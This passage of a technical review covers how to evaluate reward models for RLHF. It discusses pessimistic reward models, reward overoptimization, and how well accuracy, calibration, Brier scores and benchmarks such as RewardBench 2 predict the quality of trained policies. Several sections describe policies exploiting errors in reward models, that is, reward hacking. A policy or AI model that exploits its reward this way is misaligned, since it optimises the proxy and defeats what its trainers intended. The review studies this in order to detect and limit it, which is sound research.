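Xu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared the summaries with human ones. Selecting the best of 64 summaries gave a win rate of 39.2% with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
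|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a very poor policy, but the pessimistic reward model did not, so the method protects against overoptimization. However, using the ordinary reward model with the KL penalty gave 40.2%, almost the same as the best pessimistic result. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward model made the policy worse, which suggests that the combination was too cautious.

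The gain was larger on a second task, in which the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that had labelled the training pairs also scored the continuations, so the true reward was known. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

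## Which measurements of a reward model predict the policy it produces

Several of those trials measured only the reward model, because making a policy with every candidate takes a lot of compute. Measuring the reward model can replace testing the policy if reward models that score better also produce better policies. To check this, researchers score a set of reward models, make a policy with each, and calculate the correlation between the reward models' scores and the policies' performance. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the results follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation shows how closely the two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation.

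### Accuracy and policy quality

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward r* and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. They made one set of policies by best-of-1,280 selection and another by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

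More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A higher ratio means a better policy, even though the paper calls the outcome "policy regret".

The most accurate reward model often failed to produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues ranked its policy against the others and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. This average would be 1 if the policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

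No formula based on accuracy alone could have predicted these outcomes. If two reward models order 80% of pairs the same way, the accuracy is 80% whichever one is treated as the true reward. But swapping the two models' roles often changed the normalised drop ratio, and the most extreme values came from PPO.

Wen and colleagues compared their results with what accuracy would imply if each score were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form. If a is accuracy, the share of a policy's gain in score that is real gain in true reward is

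sin²(π(a − ½)).

This is 21% at 65% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Some reward models were far from the curve. True reward hardly declined as N grew when r* was the model trained on unflipped labels. But it declined under nearly all the other models when r* was a model trained with 15% of labels flipped, even though some combinations in the two cases had similar accuracy.

The design is limited because random flips are unlike human mistakes, which cluster on close pairs, and because 90 combinations of ten models are not 90 independent observations. In a further best-of-N test, the researchers varied the amount of training data instead of the flips, and the correlation was much lower than when they varied the size of the underlying model.

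*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to compare policies trained with nine public reward models, most of which scored high on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers built preference pairs by labelling its highest-scored response to each prompt as the winner and a response from a random rank as the loser. They then trained one policy on each model's pairs with DPO and collected 12,190 votes over six days from blind comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

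The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points. The best and worst policies were fairly close, since a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model's 1178, but the differences were within the margins of error.

The best predictor of these scores was accuracy on 16,038 human votes from the Arena, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they put accuracy in each of six categories, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale and judged each reward model by a low quantile of its six results, close to its worst category, instead of by the average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, which a good average would hide. With nine reward models, though, this rise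 could easily be chance.

DPO may also make accuracy a better predictor. This design used the reward model only to order responses from the starting policy, and accuracy measures how well it does that. The policy was not trained on the sizes of the score differences, and no reward model had to score responses from later in training.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Wen and colleagues also tested expected calibration error (ECE), using five responses to each prompt. They grouped pairs by score difference and compared the accuracy in each group with the probability the Bradley-Terry model gives for that difference. ECE had a correlation with the outcome of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. On the same responses, accuracy had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67.

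This is weak evidence against calibration, because neither method of producing a policy depended on it. Doubling all of a reward model's scores can change its ECE a lot, but best-of-N still returns the same responses, and without a KL penalty the same policy still maximises the expected score. Calibration of the score differences matters when a KL penalty with weight β limits how far the policy moves, but Wen and colleagues did not report ECE for their runs with a penalty.

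Flipping labels also makes ECE a poor guide to quality. Suppose one reward model orders 85% of pairs correctly and always assigns a probability of 95% to the response it favours. Another, trained on noisier labels, orders 70% correctly and always assigns 72%. Their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.02, so the worse model looks better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that a Llama 2 reward model's calibration error on RewardBench fell as label noise increased.

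Among public reward models, calibration and accuracy seem to go together more often. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured ECE on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though the link was imperfect. The experiment involved no policies, so it cannot show whether calibration helps predict the policy once accuracy is known. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests it might, since a benchmark that reports only accuracy can miss calibration problems that weaken the link between its scores and the final policy.

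*SWE-RM* gives a theoretical reason to care about calibration when a score stands for the probability that an attempt succeeds. Policy-gradient training multiplies each attempt's update by its score, so if attempts scored 0.7 succeed only 50% of the time, the error of 0.2 enters the update directly. An error that varies with the score can favour some attempts over others.

ECE has a more basic flaw as a target. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model can score well on measures that group predictions, such as ECE, by always predicting the average. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore reported ECE but chose between methods by the Brier score and log loss, which also reward predictions that distinguish between cases.

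Frick and colleagues included a Brier score, but they did not test it as a loss on preference pairs. Their data came from 20 language models. For each pair of these models, they calculated how confidently a reward model ranked one above the other across many responses, then compared that confidence with the ranking from human votes. Errors on individual responses can cancel out in this calculation. If people prefer language model X to language model Y on 60 of 100 prompts, a reward model could also favour X on 60 prompts but agree with people on only 20 of the 100. It would then estimate X's win rate exactly, despite an accuracy of 20%.

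Other measurements of whole language models also predicted policy quality poorly. The rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of the 20 models and the human ordering was almost unrelated to the quality of the trained policy. None of these studies correlated the Brier score or cross-entropy on held-out pairs with policy quality, so Gao and colleagues' weak evidence about held-out loss is still the closest available.

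### When a better score went with a worse policy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied their accuracy by stopping their training at different points. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

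This result is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three other reward models that were hardly more accurate than the most accurate ones under test. The judges' accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%. If a judge and a reward model disagree, either could be wrong, so the experiment cannot reliably rank policies from the most accurate reward models.

The search for the best policy, which covered many combinations of reward-model accuracy and training length, may also favour moderate accuracy. If chance affects every result, the highest one will often fall in the middle, because most of the combinations lie there. Training also stopped when the policy moved too far from its starting point, and a policy trained with a reward model that has larger score differences may reach that limit sooner. The best reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate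 ones for relevance and completeness, which fits Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance, but they gave less variable rewards for factuality.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that a high score can mislead. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding and other skills. The reward models' average results on these benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained the same language model by PPO with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks.

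Nine of the 17 reward models were built from Tulu models and trained on prompts like those in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Three more came from the same language model but were deliberately trained on flipped preferences. The last five were unlike the policy. Three were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a relative of Tulu with different later training, and two were trained only on other prompts. These five had benchmark scores of 65.8 to 72.6, yet their policies scored only 54.5 to 58.5, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy.

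The published scores give very different correlations depending on which reward models the calculation includes:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Similar to the policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Similar to the policy, without flipped preferences | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| All, without flipped preferences | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |

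Including the three deliberately bad reward models changes the correlation between benchmark score and PPO results from strongly negative to strongly positive. A developer would reject those three immediately. Among the other 14, choosing the model with the highest benchmark score would have produced the worst policy.

The Llama-based reward models had the best results of all 17 in best-of-16 selection, where the responses came from the same language model that PPO started from. Their failure in PPO therefore did not come from ranking the starting policy's responses badly. Something that matters only during training must have gone wrong, such as the spread of the scores or their reliability on the new responses that the policy learned to write. Malik and colleagues identify the mismatch but do not establish its mechanism. The poor results persisted when they weakened the KL penalty, and other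 benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint over several training settings. A developer who can test checkpoints would do the same, but this choice hides any decline after the peak and may help explain why nine reward models of such different accuracy produced nearly equal policies.

### Choosing the test pairs

How well accuracy predicts a policy depends on the prompts and responses in the test. Wen and colleagues raised the number of responses per prompt from two to five, which gives ten pairs to compare instead of one. The correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Other statistics on the same five responses, such as the rank correlation within each prompt, predicted the outcome about equally well. These differences are all small compared with the variation between test sets.

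With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts. The same 5,000 responses give 2,500 pairs at two per prompt and 10,000 at five. But annotators must rank the responses, and sorting five takes about seven comparisons. Wen and colleagues therefore also fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who made mistakes. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, though the gains shrank quickly as responses were added, but gave no clear advantage for PPO.

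The quality of the responses mattered more than which language model wrote them. Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when the test compared highly ranked responses with middling ones, and for best-of-N when it compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to the intensity of optimisation, since PPO pushed the policy further towards high rewards. The PPO result fits the earlier analysis of the top of the ranking, but the best-of-N result is more surprising because selecting from 1,280 samples almost always returns a response from the top 1% of scores.

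Testing reward models on responses from the policy's own language model had mixed effects. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with these responses and 0.53 to 0.60 with responses from three other models. For best-of-N, it was 0.64 with the policy's own model and 0.68 to 0.70 with the others. Most of these gaps are only one or two times the variation between test sets.

Matching the prompts to the task had a clearer benefit, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. PPO trains the policy on all the prompts together, so a reward model's errors in one category may affect the policy's behaviour in another.

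*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by GRPO with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%, a correlation of at least 0.77.

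RewardBench 2 makes the test harder by giving each prompt one right response and three wrong ones. A reward model that ranks the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, picks the right one only 73% of the time. Leading reward models therefore score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which leaves more room to tell them apart. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also compares one right solution with many wrong ones. Scores on its benchmark correlated strongly and positively with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

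Another part of RewardBench 2, Ties, tests the sizes of score differences. Its prompts have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scored "red" far above "green" could be perfectly accurate on pairs of right and wrong answers but would push a policy towards always answering "red". Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results, but none of the seven benchmarks directly tests this ability.

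Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and they can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies. A score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on one of three benchmarks. This check cannot be applied to an ordinary reward model, which gives only a number.

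A benchmark's correlation with policy results can also be inflated if both rely on the same criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Each pair contains a response that meets the user's criteria and another that deliberately avoids them but is otherwise good. The researchers used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The benchmark's Spearman correlation with the policies' results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But a language model judged the policies by the same criteria that had defined the good and bad responses, which gave the new benchmark an advantage.

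Six reward models are also too few to support the comparison. With only six, the Spearman correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.45 even if the two rankings were unrelated. Ma and colleagues report narrow margins of error for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 1,000 pairs in each subject area, but those margins don't account for how much the correlation would change with a different six models.

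### Why accuracy can both predict and mislead

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the range of reward models. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of r with policy quality across a wide range of models, and a developer considers only a group whose accuracies vary k times as much. If the underlying relation and the random variation around it stay the same, the correlation within that group is

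kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.51 when the spread is a third as large and to 0.33 when it is a fifth as large. Accuracy can therefore separate good reward models from bad ones but still rank the good ones poorly. Frick and colleagues chose popular, high-scoring models, partly because they would be hard to tell apart. They found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and human votes on the trained policies.

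Among the nine similar reward models in Malik and colleagues' data, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with best-of-16 results and −0.26 with PPO results. A narrow range of accuracy cannot explain this difference, because both calculations used the same reward models and benchmark scores. The difference must come from how the researchers made and tested the policies. Best-of-N only selects from the starting policy's responses, whereas PPO uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and its responses change during training.

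How strongly the policy is optimised also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance, though the evidence is noisy. Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with several KL penalties. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. The rise is plausible because a moderate penalty keeps the policy nearer the responses in the test. But their main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, gave a correlation of 0.61. That difference of 0.13 is almost as large as the effect of the penalty. The penalty also made it less likely that the most accurate reward model would produce the best policy.

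Small samples add further uncertainty. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality, treating the reward models in each study as an independent sample.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | GRPO | 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 |
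| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, similar models only | 9 | PPO | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the reward models share training data or an underlying language model. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and categories, and the highest of many estimated correlations tends to overstate the true one. Most of the intervals for trained policies overlap, so the differences between those studies may be partly due to chance.

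*Why2Speak* (2026) compared rewards for training a language model to decide when to act, and found that repeated runs with the same reward could differ more than runs with different rewards. It recommends counting training runs, rather than test questions, as the observations. By that standard, Frick and colleagues had one observation per reward model, regardless of how many people voted.

### What to measure with a given labelling budget

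A developer with no budget for labels can use public benchmarks to reject bad reward models, but these benchmarks are unlikely to identify the best of several good ones. For reinforcement learning, it also helps to choose a reward model built from the same language model as the policy and trained on similar prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model directly. Developers can also measure, without labels, how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses. Very little variation suggests that training will be slow.

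A few hundred labels are enough to usefully compare two reward models if the developer labels only pairs that the models order differently. Pairs on which they agree add equally to both accuracies, so labelling them does not affect the difference. If the models disagree on 20% of pairs, labelling 400 random pairs measures the difference in accuracy to within about 4.4 percentage points. Labelling 400 disagreements, taken from 2,000 unlabelled pairs, measures it to within about 2 points. Annotator errors still shrink the measured difference, so if annotators flip 20% of labels at random, a real difference of 5 points looks like 3.

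Best-of-N requires no policy training, so a developer can test the policy directly instead of measuring the reward model's accuracy. To compare two reward models, the developer has each choose from the same N responses to each prompt, and annotators compare the two choices wherever they differ. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points. The test uses the real value of N and the responses that users would see. It also detects errors at the top of the ranking, which a sample of random pairs would mostly miss.

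For reinforcement learning, accuracy is more useful for shortlisting reward models. A developer with a few thousand labels can spread them over the kinds of prompt the policy will receive, include good responses as well as ordinary ones, and check each reward model's accuracy in its worst category as well as on average. If β matters, the developer can use the same labels to compute the cross-entropy or Brier score, which reveal exaggerated score differences that accuracy ignores. If a program can check the answers, the developer can label many responses per prompt.

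The remaining labels are best used to compare policies from short training runs with the shortlisted reward models. It takes about 270 votes to distinguish a 56% win rate from 50%, and about 1,070 to distinguish 53% from 50%. Repeating each run shows whether a difference comes from the reward model or from chance in training. Labelling pairs of responses from later checkpoints tests whether the reward model still ranks them correctly after the policy has changed.

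A developer who has a gold model can make such checks throughout training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of learned and gold scores every 300 steps, because comparing averages can miss disagreements among the highest-scored responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Sunghwan Kim and colleagues (2025) recommend using the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal. A policy that learns very little from its reward model could show no decline in true reward.
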